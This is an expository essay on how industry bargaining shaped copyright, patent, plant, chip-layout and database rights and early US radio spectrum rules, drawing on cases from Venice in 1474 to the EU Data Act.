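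Agricultural fairs and charity benefits show how much depended on taking part in the negotiations. The sponsors of agricultural fairs approached Congress in 1967 and obtained an exemption for music at their fairs. Veterans' groups and fraternal lodges mostly stayed out of the dispute. After the Act took effect, they discovered that they needed licences for charity benefits where they paid the band. They complained, and Congress gave them their own exemption in 1982. It is hard to think of a policy reason for treating fairs better than veterans' benefits in the meantime.

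Some scholars think Litman makes the bargain sound too generous to owners. Jane Ginsburg, whose view Litman reports, points out that the Act covers performances and displays only when they are public, and that the right to resell a purchased copy and the fair use doctrine are both broad limits on owners. Tushnet (2026), in *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*, reports a speaker's view that the Act was a set of careful balances. Record companies, for example, got no right to payment when radio stations played their recordings, because the stations and the musicians who recorded cover versions prevailed over them. Tushnet remarks that this is much the same as Litman's own account, and it does fit, because radio stations were well represented by then and protected themselves.

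Home video recording is harder to reconcile with Litman's account, because people who taped television programmes at home had nobody representing them and still won. Film studios sued Sony for selling the recorders, and in 1984 the Supreme Court found that recording a programme to watch later was fair use. Litman argues that the Court had to stretch fair use because the negotiators had left it no other general exception. Even if she is right, the result shows that courts can protect a group that was absent from the negotiations if the statute contains at least one flexible exception.

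### Cable television

Cable television developed while the talks were going on. In the 1950s operators built large shared antennas and ran wires to homes with poor reception. Microwave links then let them bring in stations from distant cities, and local broadcasters began to see cable as a threat. The operators claimed they owed nothing for passing on a broadcast. Film studios and broadcasters replied that cable companies were charging customers for other people's programmes.

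The Supreme Court agreed with the cable operators twice, in 1968 for local signals and in 1974 for distant ones. But after the first ruling, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, restricted distant signals, and this pushed the operators to negotiate. A deal in 1969 failed because the broadcasters' association could not persuade its members to ratify it. The White House then brokered another deal, but the operators began to disown its copyright terms after they won in 1974. The operators and the film studios then reached an agreement without the broadcasters, and Congress put it into the Copyright Act of 1976.

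Under this agreement, cable companies could retransmit local stations and network programmes for free. They could retransmit other distant programmes under a compulsory licence, for a fee that depended on how many distant stations they carried. An earlier Senate version would have given networks and local broadcasters part of the licence fees, but the final version removed their share.

The broadcasters missed the last meeting and lost, as Litman would predict. They were also the older and better established industry, so the episode is evidence against any simple rule that incumbents win. But their absence does not fully explain why cable did so well. After 1974, cable operators owed no copyright fees if Congress passed nothing, while the studios needed a new law to be paid at all. The agreement became the longest section of the Act, and Litman judges that it was obsolete before it took effect.

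### The internet companies' safe harbour

Twenty years later the newcomers were companies that carried or stored other people's files on the internet. In 1995 a Clinton administration working group argued that existing law already made them liable when their customers infringed copyright, and opposed a general exemption. A bill based on its report stalled in 1996, partly because telephone companies and online services objected. They held out for protection from liability and negotiated its terms with the film, music and publishing industries, which led to the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. *Digital Copyright* (Litman 2006) includes this period in its history of industry bargaining.

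The safe harbour protects a company from damages for transmitting, temporarily storing, hosting or linking to its users' material. To qualify, a hosting company must, among other things, remove material after a copyright owner sends a valid notice and have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It does not have to monitor what its users post.

The same Act made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works or to sell tools for doing so. In a pattern very close to that of 1976, the prohibition applies to everyone, with detailed exceptions for libraries, encryption researchers, software developers who need their programs to work with other programs, and a few others, but none for people who want to back up a film they have bought.

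The safe harbour, however, has also helped companies founded after the talks. YouTube started in 2005, and in 2013 a federal trial court accepted its safe-harbour defence against the media company Viacom. YouTube qualified because the Act describes what a service does, such as storing material at a user's direction, rather than listing the industries that negotiated it. The cable licence, by contrast, was tied to particular kinds of signal and to regulations that soon changed. An exception can therefore cover companies that arrive after it is negotiated, if its wording is general enough.

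### Could Congress have done it another way?

The main defence of these bargains is that they can become law. Kaminstein came to believe that compromise between the industries was the only way to get a modern copyright statute. Earlier experience supported this view. Fisher's expert proposals had met strong opposition, and the companies excluded in 1905 had shown that they could delay a bill for years. The Copyright Office thought several of the late compromises in the 1976 Act were bad policy, but the Register recommended them to Congress anyway.

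But negotiation often failed too. Industry representatives met repeatedly in the 1920s and 1930s without producing a new Act. One bill passed the House in 1931 but died in the Senate, where broadcasters, cinema owners and others had demanded new hearings. During the Depression, some groups withdrew their concessions. Congress has also legislated without an industry deal at least once, in 1980, when it added rules for computer software to the copyright statute using text suggested by an expert commission. Litman calls this a single, notable exception, and the amendment was small, so it is weak evidence that experts could have delivered a complete revision.

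The claim that people obey negotiated laws has less support. Record companies lawfully replaced the statutory two-cent licence with a private one on better terms, which suggests that the bargain had not settled the price. Home taping spread among millions of people who had not agreed to any bargain, and copyright owners came to worry that rights they could not enforce were breeding disrespect for copyright. A compromise gives the firms that signed it a reason to comply, at least while it suits them, but it does not give that reason to anyone else.

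The 1909 bargain was better than the later ones partly because the House committee had its own view of copyright. It wrote that Congress grants copyright primarily to benefit the public, and must weigh the encouragement to authors against the harm of a monopoly. It therefore rejected the exclusive right that the conferences had proposed, and the industries had to find terms that kept the market open. By the 1960s, in Litman's account, Congress had in effect promised to enact whatever all the industries could support. Nobody at the meetings represented the public as a whole, and a few congressional staff attended only as observers.

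## Patents, from royal grants to a law drafted by patent lawyers

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited number of years, to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor has to describe it well enough for a skilled worker to reproduce it, so that anyone can use it when the patent expires. Unlike copyright, which protects only against copying, a patent can also be enforced against someone who had the same idea independently.

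A patent does not guarantee that its owner may use the invention. If one person patents a needle and another patents a sewing machine that needs it, neither can make or sell the machine without the other's consent. Much of the later history of patents comes from such deadlocks.

### Venice and its guilds

The Venetian Senate passed the first general patent law on 19 March 1474, by 116 votes to 10 according to the translation in History Walks Venice's *Venetian Patent law*. Anyone who built a useful device that was new to Venetian territory could register it with a city office, and for ten years nobody else could make it without permission. An imitator had to pay 100 ducats and lost the copy. The government could use the device for its own needs, but only if the inventor operated it.

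Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on the Venetian Statute of 1474*, thinks the law mostly put existing customs in writing, and notes that later petitioners did not appeal to it. But the law tied grants to stated conditions, whereas earlier grants had been individual favours. It also created a right outside the guilds, whose monopolies never expired. For instance, Cosmo Scatini, a Florentine, obtained a patent for dyeing silk black and could then join the Venetian dyers' guild.

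Officials still often consulted the guilds about applications, and the silk spinners opposed a patent on a water-powered spinning mill. Patent holders were also expected to let guild members use their inventions for a reasonable fee. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2020), in *Market Power and Patent Strategies*, count 43 patents from 1474 to 1500 and 471 in the second half of the sixteenth century. Using the rules of 340 guilds, they find less patenting in trades where the guild strongly restricted entry and competition.

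This could mean that strong guilds blocked patents, or that their members earned enough without patents. Comino and colleagues expect both effects, but we cannot distinguish them using the Senate's records, which omit rejected applications. Either way, the incumbents had influence over individual grants under a law that was open to outsiders.

### Parliament and the royal monopolies

English monarchs issued patents for much more than inventions. *Generally Inconvenient* (Dent, 2009) describes how some patents under Elizabeth I and James I let the holder ignore a statute, while others put a private person or company in charge of a trade or of collecting fines. These patents cost the Crown little and could reward a courtier or raise money. In 1598 Elizabeth gave Edward Darcy a 21-year monopoly on making, importing and selling playing cards. A court struck it down in 1603, but the Crown went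 on granting monopolies.

The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 declared such grants void. Its best-known exception allowed patents of up to 14 years on "new manufactures" for the "true and first inventor", according to the text reproduced in IPMall's *English Statute of Monopolies of 1623*. In practice, "inventor" included someone who brought a technique from abroad. A patent also could not raise prices at home, hurt trade or be "generally inconvenient".

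The other exceptions reveal more about who had influence. Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624* (2008) explains the exceptions for printing and weapons, and Dent discusses most of the rest.

| What the Act spared | Who gained | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing invention patents of up to 21 years | Their holders | Grandfathering |
| Privileges of towns, guilds and merchant companies | The City of London and the trading companies | Influence in Parliament, and a belief that companies supported trade and jobs |
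| Printing | The Crown and the printers it favoured | Control of political news |
| Gunpowder and cannon | The Crown and its suppliers | Defence |
| Glass | Sir Robert Mansell, who held the patent | The price of getting the bill through the Lords |
| Alum, a blue pigment called smalt, and the Newcastle coal traders | The existing holders | Probably bargaining, though little evidence survives |

The glass exception is the clearest concession to one person, Mansell. The Commons had condemned his patent in 1621 for raising prices, and accepted the exception only so that the bill would pass. His defenders could at least argue that his process saved wood by burning coal. The exception for companies mattered more, because after 1624 it gave the Company of Card Makers statutory authority for the same monopoly that the court had voided in 1603, when Darcy held it.

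Dent doubts the usual story that Parliament acted for an angry public. The only specific remark Dent found from an ordinary person was a curse on monopolies that the minister Robert Cecil overheard from his coach. Some members of the Commons spoke for London's companies and others for merchants in rival ports. Prince Charles was willing to concede a good deal at home in return for money to fight Spain. Courtiers' rights, which depended on royal favour, were easier to take away than those of companies with allies in the Commons.

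That suggests capture but doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The surviving evidence shows who benefited from the exception for companies much more clearly than who asked for it. The clause also left the companies' privileges with the same force as before "and of none other", so it protected an old advantage without formally adding to it. The 14-year patent for inventions, the part that outlasted the bargain, favoured no established trade.

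### A patent for thirty dollars

The United States kept the English term of 14 years but changed almost everything about how to get a patent. Congress set the fee at $3.70 plus copying costs in 1790, then raised it to $30 in 1793 and kept it there until 1861. Khan, an economic historian, puts the cost of an English patent before the reform of 1852 at £100 to £120, about four times the average annual income. Extending the patent to Scotland and Ireland could bring the cost to £350. An English application had to pass through seven offices and needed the monarch's signature twice.

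In Britain, patent fees supported Crown employees, who had good reason to resist reform, and applicants needed agents to guide them through the offices. Khan and Sokoloff (2004), in *Institutions and Technological Innovation During Early Economic Growth*, note that patent agents and lawyers were among the old system's defenders. Parliament cut the initial fee to £25 in 1852 but rejected the American practice of checking whether an invention was new.

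America had tried that practice twice. From 1790 three senior officials, including Thomas Jefferson, examined applications, but they had too much other work. From 1793 the government simply registered patents and let the courts decide which were valid. In 1836 Congress created a Patent Office with trained examiners. Its employees could not obtain patents, and applicants could challenge its decisions in court.

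Examination helped inventors who had no capital. Under a registration system, each potential buyer has to find out whether a patent is valid, so five of them may pay for the same search. An examiner does the search once and publishes the result, so a mechanic who cannot afford a factory can sell his patent to a manufacturer. The Patent Office recorded 2,108 patent transfers in 1845 and more than 9,000 a year by the 1870s.

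Khan and Sokoloff studied more than 400 well-known American inventors born before 1886 to see who benefited. Among those born up to 1845, people with only primary or secondary schooling received roughly 75 to 80 percent of the patents. Their patents were as likely to be sold and to be cited in later applications as those of inventors who had been to college. In most of the generations studied, at least half the inventors earned much of their income from inventions by selling or licensing the rights.

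An established trade probably did not write these rules, since a manufacturer worried about competition would have little reason to want cheap patents that a stranger could obtain by post. Khan's book *The Democratization of Invention* treats the American rules as a deliberate attempt to promote the general welfare, and contrasts them with British and French institutions that reflected their oligarchic origins.

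### How open was it?

The schooling figures are less egalitarian than they first appear. Fewer than 3 percent of Americans graduated from college even in 1900, so college-educated inventors had far more than their share of patents. Schooling is also only a rough guide to family wealth, and the sample consists of people famous enough for a biographical dictionary, all but one of them men. The $30 fee was still a month's wages for a labourer earning a dollar a day. In 1858 the Attorney General confirmed that neither an enslaved inventor nor the inventor's owner could patent the invention.

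The early laws also disadvantaged foreigners by limiting patents to citizens and to residents, who at times had to declare that they intended to become citizens. American manufacturers could therefore use a foreigner's unpatented invention without paying. The 1836 Act allowed foreigners to obtain patents but charged them $300, or $500 if they were British. These fees lasted until 1861. The rules protected domestic producers but did not favour established American firms over new ones.

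The comparison with Britain is also open to question. *Patents, Invention and Democracy in Britain and the United States to 1852* (Bottomley, 2019) discusses the suggestion that Britain's high fees, archaic procedure and hostile courts were meant to restrict access. High fees can have other causes, and officials whose income came from them would have defended them no matter who applied.

These objections weaken the contrast, but they don't make the American law a case of capture. They also leave out what happened after patents were granted. Patents that are easy to sell are also easy to accumulate, and an industry's leading firms could use contracts to gain the control that Congress had not given them.

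### The Sewing Machine Combination

By the 1850s no one could make a practical sewing machine without infringing several patents. Elias Howe, who had patented a machine in 1846, had failed to sell it and lived by suing or licensing manufacturers. Singer, Wheeler & Wilson and Grover & Baker held other essential patents, and they were suing one another. Economists call overlapping rights like these a patent thicket. When the parties gathered in Albany, New York, for a trial in October 1856, Orlando Potter, a lawyer and the president of Grover & Baker, proposed that they combine their patents.

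The result was the first American patent pool, an arrangement in which patent owners license their patents to one another and often to outsiders. Mossoff describes its terms in *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket*. Every manufacturer, including the three in the pool, paid $15 per machine. Howe received $5 for each machine sold in the United States and $1 for each one exported. Some of the rest went into a fund for lawsuits, and the four members divided what remained. Howe had refused to join until the others also promised to license at least 24 manufacturers.

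If the members took equal shares and the legal fund is ignored, each received $2.50 for every machine sold domestically, and Howe also received his special royalty. Any firm that made 1,000 machines paid $15,000, but a manufacturing member got $2,500 of that back and collected another $2,500 for every 1,000 machines its rivals sold. The $15 fee was 12 percent of the $125 that Singer charged for a machine. In 1860 the pool cut the fee to $7 and Howe's royalty to $1.

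The pool therefore made it more expensive to enter the trade but did not prevent it. It usually granted licences to firms that asked, except those that wanted to copy a member's own model. Howe had the strongest interest in admitting newcomers, because he earned money on every machine and had no factory to protect. But firms without a licence faced lawsuits, and in 1859 one judge ordered injunctions in fifteen cases at once. Critics accused the members of fixing prices and of lobbying to extend their patents. Most of the pool's records burned, so nobody can count the firms that it refused or discouraged.

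Mossoff argues that the pool shows patent owners can resolve a deadlock without help from Congress or the courts. Each owner was losing money to litigation and so had a reason to settle, which they could do under ordinary contract law. Other scholars had treated patent thickets as a modern problem that called for weaker patents. Mossoff credits the settlement with freeing Singer to expand, and by the time the pool ended in 1877, Singer made more than half of the machines sold.

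The agreement reduced litigation, but its effect on sales is harder to establish. Singer's sales had already tripled between 1855 and 1856, when the firm began to let customers pay by instalments, and the pool came too late to explain most of that increase. Four owners who happened to be in the same city could also reach a deal more easily than hundreds could have. Mossoff replies that four was a large number when bargaining required travel. Even so, buyers and excluded manufacturers took no part in the settlement, and the pool's members could split the cost of settling among themselves and pass it on.

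### The radio pool

The radio industry reached a similar deadlock over the vacuum tube, which detected and amplified signals. The Marconi company owned a patent on a tube with two elements, and the American telephone company AT&T held Lee de Forest's patent on adding a third. After a court ruled in 1916 that de Forest's tube infringed Marconi's patent, neither company could lawfully make the three-element tube without the other's permission. The government avoided the problem during the First World War by protecting its suppliers from patent suits.

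In 1919 General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) with encouragement from the US Navy, which did not want a British-controlled company to dominate American radio. RCA bought Marconi's American business. Between 1919 and 1921 General Electric, RCA, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to run its banana ships, agreed to share their patents.

These contracts ended the deadlock, much as Mossoff's argument would predict, although the Navy had helped to bring the first parties together. They also divided the business, with General Electric and Westinghouse making receivers for RCA to sell and AT&T keeping most rights in radio connected to the telephone network. The companies could have shared the patents without staying out of one another's markets, so the need to break the deadlock cannot justify that part of the agreement.

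Many small firms made receivers anyway, often without a licence. In 1927 RCA began to offer licences at 7.5 percent of sales, with a minimum payment of $100,000 a year. Firms with sales below about $1.3 million owed the minimum, which was a quarter of revenue for a firm with $400,000 in sales. The minimum was therefore a much greater barrier to small firms than the sewing-machine fee had been.

By then the United States had antitrust laws, which it had lacked in 1856. The Justice Department sued the radio companies in 1930. Under a settlement two years later, General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their shares in RCA, and the companies could no longer have exclusive patent licences. RCA kept its patents and its licensing business. Separately, the government controlled who could broadcast by licensing stations to use a frequency.

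### The lawyers' statute

By the 1940s the Supreme Court had become sceptical of patents. In 1941 it suggested that an invention had to show a "flash of creative genius", and in 1944 it made it much harder to sue a company that supplied parts for someone else's infringing product. Patent lawyers wanted both rulings reversed. They might represent a patent owner one month and an alleged infringer the next, but as a profession they had more work when patents were worth obtaining and enforcing.

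Patent lawyers largely wrote the Patent Act of 1952. P. J. Federico, a senior official at the Patent Office, prepared a draft for a House subcommittee, and the patent lawyers' associations formed a committee to revise it. The committee's small drafting group included Giles Rich, a New York patent lawyer who had campaigned for years to restore suits against suppliers. The Justice Department objected to the provisions allowing such suits, but Congress adopted them.

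The Act also replaced the old, vague requirement of "invention" with a test of whether the advance would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. It made how the inventor arrived at the idea irrelevant, which ended the "flash of genius" test. When a senator asked whether the bill changed the law, Pat McCarran, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said it codified existing law. The Senate passed it without real debate.

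The supplier clauses look more like capture than the obviousness test does. Supporters of the clauses had lost in court and then helped write the replacement, and the Justice Department had argued against them. The obviousness test gave judges a clearer question, and it could defeat a patent as well as save one. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant to lower the standard for a patent. But in 1980, by five votes to four, the Court read the supplier clauses broadly and relied heavily on what Rich had told Congress.

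Rich had by then been a judge for 24 years on a specialised court that heard appeals from the Patent Office. In 1982 Congress merged that court into a new Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, to hear patent appeals from the whole country. The regional courts had disagreed so much that litigants raced to file in a favourable one. Research-based companies supported the change, while patent lawyers were divided. The new court, which Rich joined along with his colleagues, was friendlier to patent owners than many of the regional courts had been.

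In 1998, aged 94, Rich wrote the Federal Circuit's opinion in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group*. Signature had patented a computer system for managing mutual funds that pooled their investments. After failing to agree on a licence, State Street asked the courts to invalidate the patent. Rich ruled that the system was eligible because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", in this case a share price. He also rejected the idea that business methods could not be patented, citing the 1952 Act. Applications for business-method patents rose sharply afterwards.

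The Supreme Court later withdrew much of what Rich had allowed. In 2010 it rejected a patent on a way to hedge the risk of changing energy prices and declined to endorse Rich's test. Only four of the nine justices, however, would have excluded business methods entirely. In 2014 the Court held unanimously that using an ordinary computer to carry out an abstract idea was not enough for a patent. Banks had also gone to Congress, and in 2011 they obtained a special procedure for challenging business-method patents in financial services. The procedure lasted until 2020.

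## Rights made for one industry, from new plants to databases

Congress was writing intellectual property rules for single trades long before it gave banks their own way to challenge patents. These trades usually sold something that was cheap to copy and fit poorly into existing law. A new rose hardly resembled an invention, a chip's layout was too functional for copyright, and a telephone directory contained only facts. Lawyers call a right made for such a case *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind". Plant patents are formally patents, but they too have their own rules.

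| | Plant Patent Act (US, 1930) | Semiconductor Chip Protection Act (US, 1984) | Database Directive (EU, 1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can stop | Reproducing a new variety from cuttings, buds or roots | Copying a chip's layout, or importing or selling chips that contain it | Taking all or a substantial part of a database's contents |
| Length | 17 years | 10 years | 15 years, starting again after substantial new investment |
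| How to get it | Apply to the Patent Office | Apply to register within two years of first commercial use | Automatic |
| Main limit | No protection for seeds, or for potatoes and other tubers | Rivals may study the layout to design their own chip | Lawful users may reuse small parts |

### The nurserymen's patent

Developing a rose could take twelve years, and fewer than one seedling in a thousand succeeded commercially. A competitor who got hold of one plant could graft ten more by January, 100 by March and 1,000 by May. *Did Plant Patents Create the American Rose?* (Moser and Rhode, 2012) describes how Stark Brothers, a Missouri nursery, protected its first Golden Delicious apple tree in the 1910s by building a cage around it and fitting a burglar alarm.

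Paul Stark led the campaign for plant patents, and the nurserymen's association spent about $12,000 on it in 1930. Thomas Edison supported the campaign, predicting that patents would produce many more breeders like his late friend Luther Burbank, who had created over 800 varieties. When Representative Fiorello LaGuardia remarked that Burbank had done very well without protection, the bill's supporters produced a letter from Burbank to Stark. In it, Burbank complained that a man could patent a mousetrap, but if he bred a valuable new fruit he would be lucky if anyone connected his name with it. Stark Brothers had financed some of Burbank's work and took over his business when he died.

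Seed companies wanted protection too, but Stark persuaded them to wait. He reasoned that they could ask for more once Congress had accepted that breeders had any rights. Plant scientists also objected that varieties grown from seed would not stay genetically stable. Congress also left out potatoes and other tubers, possibly to keep basic foods out of private monopolies, though another argument was that infringement would be hard to prove. Stark's plan eventually worked, and in 1970 Congress created a right for plants grown from seed.

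The Act did not cover plants that had been on sale for more than two years, but the Patent Office applied this rule leniently. Most of the plants it had patented by 1934 dated from before 1930. In 1933 alone it granted nine patents on Burbank's old stock. These patents rewarded work already done, as did the 21-year term for old books in the Statute of Anne.

### Counting roses

By 1970 the Patent Office had granted 3,010 plant patents, nearly half of them for roses. The ten breeders with the most patents all had ties to major companies. The patent count may overstate the system's success, because a nursery might patent a rose only for fear that someone else would do so first and sue. Moser and Rhode therefore used the American Rose Society's register of new varieties. Registration gives a rose an official name but no legal protection, so a breeder has no defensive reason to register.

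For "Did Plant Patents Create the American Rose?", Petra Moser and Paul Rhode used the nursery trade's lists to find the common names of patented roses. They then matched 90 percent of the rose patents to the register of new roses by the rose's name, its breeder and the breeder's location. Breeders had patented only 18 percent of the roses registered between 1931 and 1970, or 1,341 out of 7,436. American breeders created 39 percent of new roses between 1900 and 1930, but only 21 percent in the four decades after the Plant Patent Act of 1930. Only one American, Eugene Boerner of the nursery Jackson & Perkins, was among the ten breeders with the most registrations.

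The register counts every rose equally, however well it sold, and the American share might have fallen further without patents. Still, the war badly disrupted European nurseries, which should have helped American breeders increase their share. The figures are therefore good evidence against the claim that the Act created an American rose-breeding industry.

Hutton, in *Plant Patents*, is much more favourable and names the Peace rose as the breakthrough with the greatest impact. But Peace came from the French firm Meilland, which sent it to an American nursery on the last plane before the German occupation. Patents may have made foreign breeders more willing to send their plants to America. That would be a benefit, although Congress had hoped to encourage breeding at home.

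Large nurseries did well under the Act. Breeders assigned a third of new rose patents to others, usually nurseries, in 1931 and 82 percent by 1943. Patents were probably only part of the reason, because large operations have an advantage in modern rose breeding. Boerner alone made more than 250,000 crosses a year in the 1940s and 1950s, which few amateurs could attempt.

### The chip right that few companies used

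Chip makers build chips in layers, using patterns called masks to shape each layer. In the 1970s American companies complained that rivals were copying these patterns and, as The TMCA's *How technology made a copyright law obsolete* recounts, selling the chips at a fraction of the price. Patents did not help much, because a layout could take years of work without containing anything inventive enough to patent.

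The industry disagreed about the remedy. When Congress considered a bill in 1979, some chip makers objected that it might outlaw the normal practice of studying competitors' products. The 1984 Act therefore let a company copy a layout to analyse it, then use what it learned in an original layout of its own. A company that copied three-quarters of a chip and redesigned the rest would still infringe.

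In the best-known case, Brooktree, which made chips for computer displays, won about $26 million from Advanced Micro Devices for infringing its layouts and patents. Advanced Micro Devices cited the time and money it had spent on analysis and design, but the jury did not accept that the result was original. Very few other cases followed. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* explains that chip companies relied on patents and trade secrets instead, and registered few layouts because they did not want to disclose them. Chips also became so specialised that a stolen piece of one design was of little use in another product.

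The Act may have deterred copying in its early years, but the small number of registrations suggests that it did not do so for long. Di Giacomo writes in *The SCPA* that an owner who does not apply within two years loses the right, so most layouts soon had no protection under the Act. The Act also probably had little effect on output. American chip makers fell behind Japanese ones in world sales in the mid-1980s and overtook them again in the early 1990s, but few of them used the right, so it can explain little of either change.

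### Europe's experiment with databases

Officials at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did more than any one company to start the database right. They wanted to catch up with the United States, which produced 56 percent of commercial CD-ROM titles in the early 1990s, compared with Europe's 15 percent. They also wanted a common rule, because Britain gave copyright to a compilation if making it took enough work, while France and the Netherlands required some creativity. The Directive applied the creativity test everywhere and created the new right for databases that failed it but had required substantial investment.

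The new right is much closer to ownership of facts than copyright is, because it covers the contents of a database rather than how its author selected or arranged them. During the drafting, lawmakers discussed compulsory licences for databases that had no competitor, but in the end they only asked the Commission to reconsider the idea in its regular reviews.

The European Commission's first review of the database right, the *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), counted European entries in a leading commercial directory of databases. The number rose from 3,092 in 1998, when member states were due to apply the Directive, to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had no proven effect on database production. It listed repeal as an option but warned that the database industry would resist it.

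The industry strongly supported the database right, though the sample was small. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reports that the Commission surveyed 500 companies and organisations and received 101 replies. Three-quarters of those who replied knew about the right, and 80 percent of that group felt protected by it.

The second review, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), again found no proven effect. Most database owners in its survey said the Directive had not influenced their decisions to invest. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of directory entries had fallen from 33 to 24 percent, while the American share had risen from 62 to 72 percent. In 2013 the directory listed 14,604 American databases and 4,684 European ones, still a ratio of about three to one.

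These figures are weak evidence, because the directory counts a small database the same as a huge one, and nobody knows how many databases Europe would have produced without the right. The collapse of internet companies after 2000 may explain some of the early decline, but it hit American companies too. At the least, the right did not close the gap as the Commission had intended.

### The horse-racing case

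Several court cases could have made the database right much more valuable to some companies. The British Horseracing Board organised racing in Britain and kept a database of horses, races and runners. William Hill, a large bookmaker, took the day's runners and races from newspapers and a subscription service, and showed them on its betting website. The Board sued. Football leagues brought similar cases against betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece over their fixture lists.

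In four judgments issued together in November 2004, the European Court of Justice ruled that money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing information counts towards the database right, but money spent on creating the information does not. The British Horseracing Board decided when each race would take place and which horses would run, so it had created the data that the bookmaker William Hill used. The Board's database qualified for protection, but William Hill had not taken a substantial part of it. The football fixture lists did not qualify at all, because writing down a match was part of scheduling it.

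The Board spent about £4 million a year assembling the database, according to *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, and Pinsent Masons reports that the Board valued its lost licensing income at £100 million a year. Racing needs a list of runners whether or not bookmakers pay for it, so most of that £100 million would have been economic rent. Nobody else could have compiled a competing list before the Board made its decisions. The ruling removed this kind of monopoly, but the boundary between creating data and recording existing facts is still uncertain. In 2010 a German court protected a motorway company's toll records because it considered the vehicles' journeys existing facts that the company had recorded.

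### Why Congress said no

American courts went in the opposite direction. Some had given copyright to directories as a reward for hard work, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*. Feist, a publisher, had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory after Rural refused to license them. The justices held unanimously that the Constitution allows copyright only in original expression, so anyone may copy facts, however much work went into collecting them.

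The Directive gave large publishers a new argument for reversing that result. The Directive protected foreign databases only if their home countries offered similar protection, much as the 1984 chip law had for foreign chips. American publishers could therefore say they would be at a disadvantage in Europe, although a company with a subsidiary there could probably qualify for protection anyway. The first bill, in 1996, would have protected databases for 25 years, but it died without further discussion.

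The main supporters of the next database protection bill were Reed Elsevier and Thomson, which owned the two big legal databases, according to Band and Kono's *The Database Protection Debate in the 106th Congress*. The House passed the bill twice in 1998, the second time as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But the Justice Department thought it might violate freedom of speech, and the Commerce Department worried about its effect on research and about databases with no alternative source. Trosow recounts in *Sui Generis Database Legislation* that the bill had little support in the Senate and that negotiators from the two chambers dropped it.

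In 1999 its supporters tried again, now with help from the stock exchanges. Bloomberg and the brokerage Charles Schwab feared that the exchanges would use the law to charge more for share prices. Libraries, universities and scientists also opposed the bill. The House Commerce Committee sided with these groups and wrote a narrower bill that banned only the sale of a duplicate database in direct competition with the original. The Judiciary Committee preferred the broad version. House leaders told the two committees to agree, and when they couldn't, both bills died.

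In 2004 the Judiciary Committee approved another broad bill by 16 votes to 7, over the objections of Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Google and Yahoo, according to a news report quoted in *More on database bill* (Suber, 2004). Members of the Commerce Committee again backed a narrower alternative. *Washington Hotline*, in College & Research Libraries News, called the two "dueling database bills", and neither became law.

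So other large businesses helped defeat the publishers, as with Aeolian's piano rolls. Banks, search engine companies and telephone companies used data as an input and could afford to lobby. The American database industry nevertheless kept growing. Trosow cites the researcher Stephen Maurer, who found that companies protected their databases with contracts, passwords and frequent updates, or let customers search but not download them. This shows that a large database industry can manage without this particular right, though it doesn't prove that legal protection is useless, because America's lead was older than *Feist*.

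### Why some rights last

A special right is most useful to its sponsors when they have no other good way to prevent copying. A nursery has to sell the plant itself, and a contract with one gardener does not bind a stranger who takes a cutting. People also still propagate roses much as they did in 1930. Chip makers could also use patents and secrecy, and their technology changed quickly. Database companies are in between, because contracts bind their customers but not outsiders who copy the data from a website. The European Commission found in 2018 that owners mostly invoked the right once a dispute had begun, and seldom in ordinary licensing.

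Whether a right lasts also depends on how much its owner has to do. A chip maker has to register each layout, so the right falls out of use where companies don't find registration worthwhile. The database right arises automatically and can be renewed by further investment, so it remains in force even for owners who never planned to use it. Anyone who wants to combine several databases may still need a lawyer to check whether the right applies.

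A right's survival is therefore weak evidence that it increased production. Nurseries kept patenting roses while the American share of new varieties fell, and European publishers defended the database right although the Commission twice failed to link it to an increase in databases. The imbalance Olson described between a few organised companies and many scattered users also made repeal harder. Only 113 people and organisations answered the Commission's public consultation in 2017. The EU has since narrowed the right instead of repealing it. Its 2023 Data Act prevents manufacturers from using the right to claim data generated by connected products such as cars and industrial machines.

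## Radio spectrum and the American broadcasters

Unlike a database, which any number of people can use at once, a radio frequency can serve only one station in an area at a time. A transmitter sends out a wave that oscillates a set number of times a second, and a receiver picks out a station by responding to waves near that frequency. If two stations share a frequency, the receiver adds their waves together and the listener hears both programmes. If their frequencies differ slightly, the waves drift in and out of step, which produces a tone. Stations at 990 and 991 kilohertz, for example, create a whistle of 1,000 cycles per second. In early 1927 the magazine Radio Broadcast reported that one New York station had hired a former mayor to sue another for "planting a steady whistle on its programs".

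Stations that are far enough apart can share a frequency. The number of stations that can operate therefore depends on their power, the distance between them, and how much of the spectrum the government opens to broadcasting.

### Hoover's unofficial property system

The Radio Act of 1912, passed after the sinking of the Titanic, required transmitter operators to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Licences were free and gave nobody exclusive use of a frequency. This worked for ships and telegraph operators, but regular broadcasting to the public began in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. The economist Thomas Hazlett writes in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that the Commerce Department at first made them all share a single frequency. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, complained in *The Urgent Need for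 Radio Legislation* that the 1912 Act reserved a large band for the government and that only Congress could release it.

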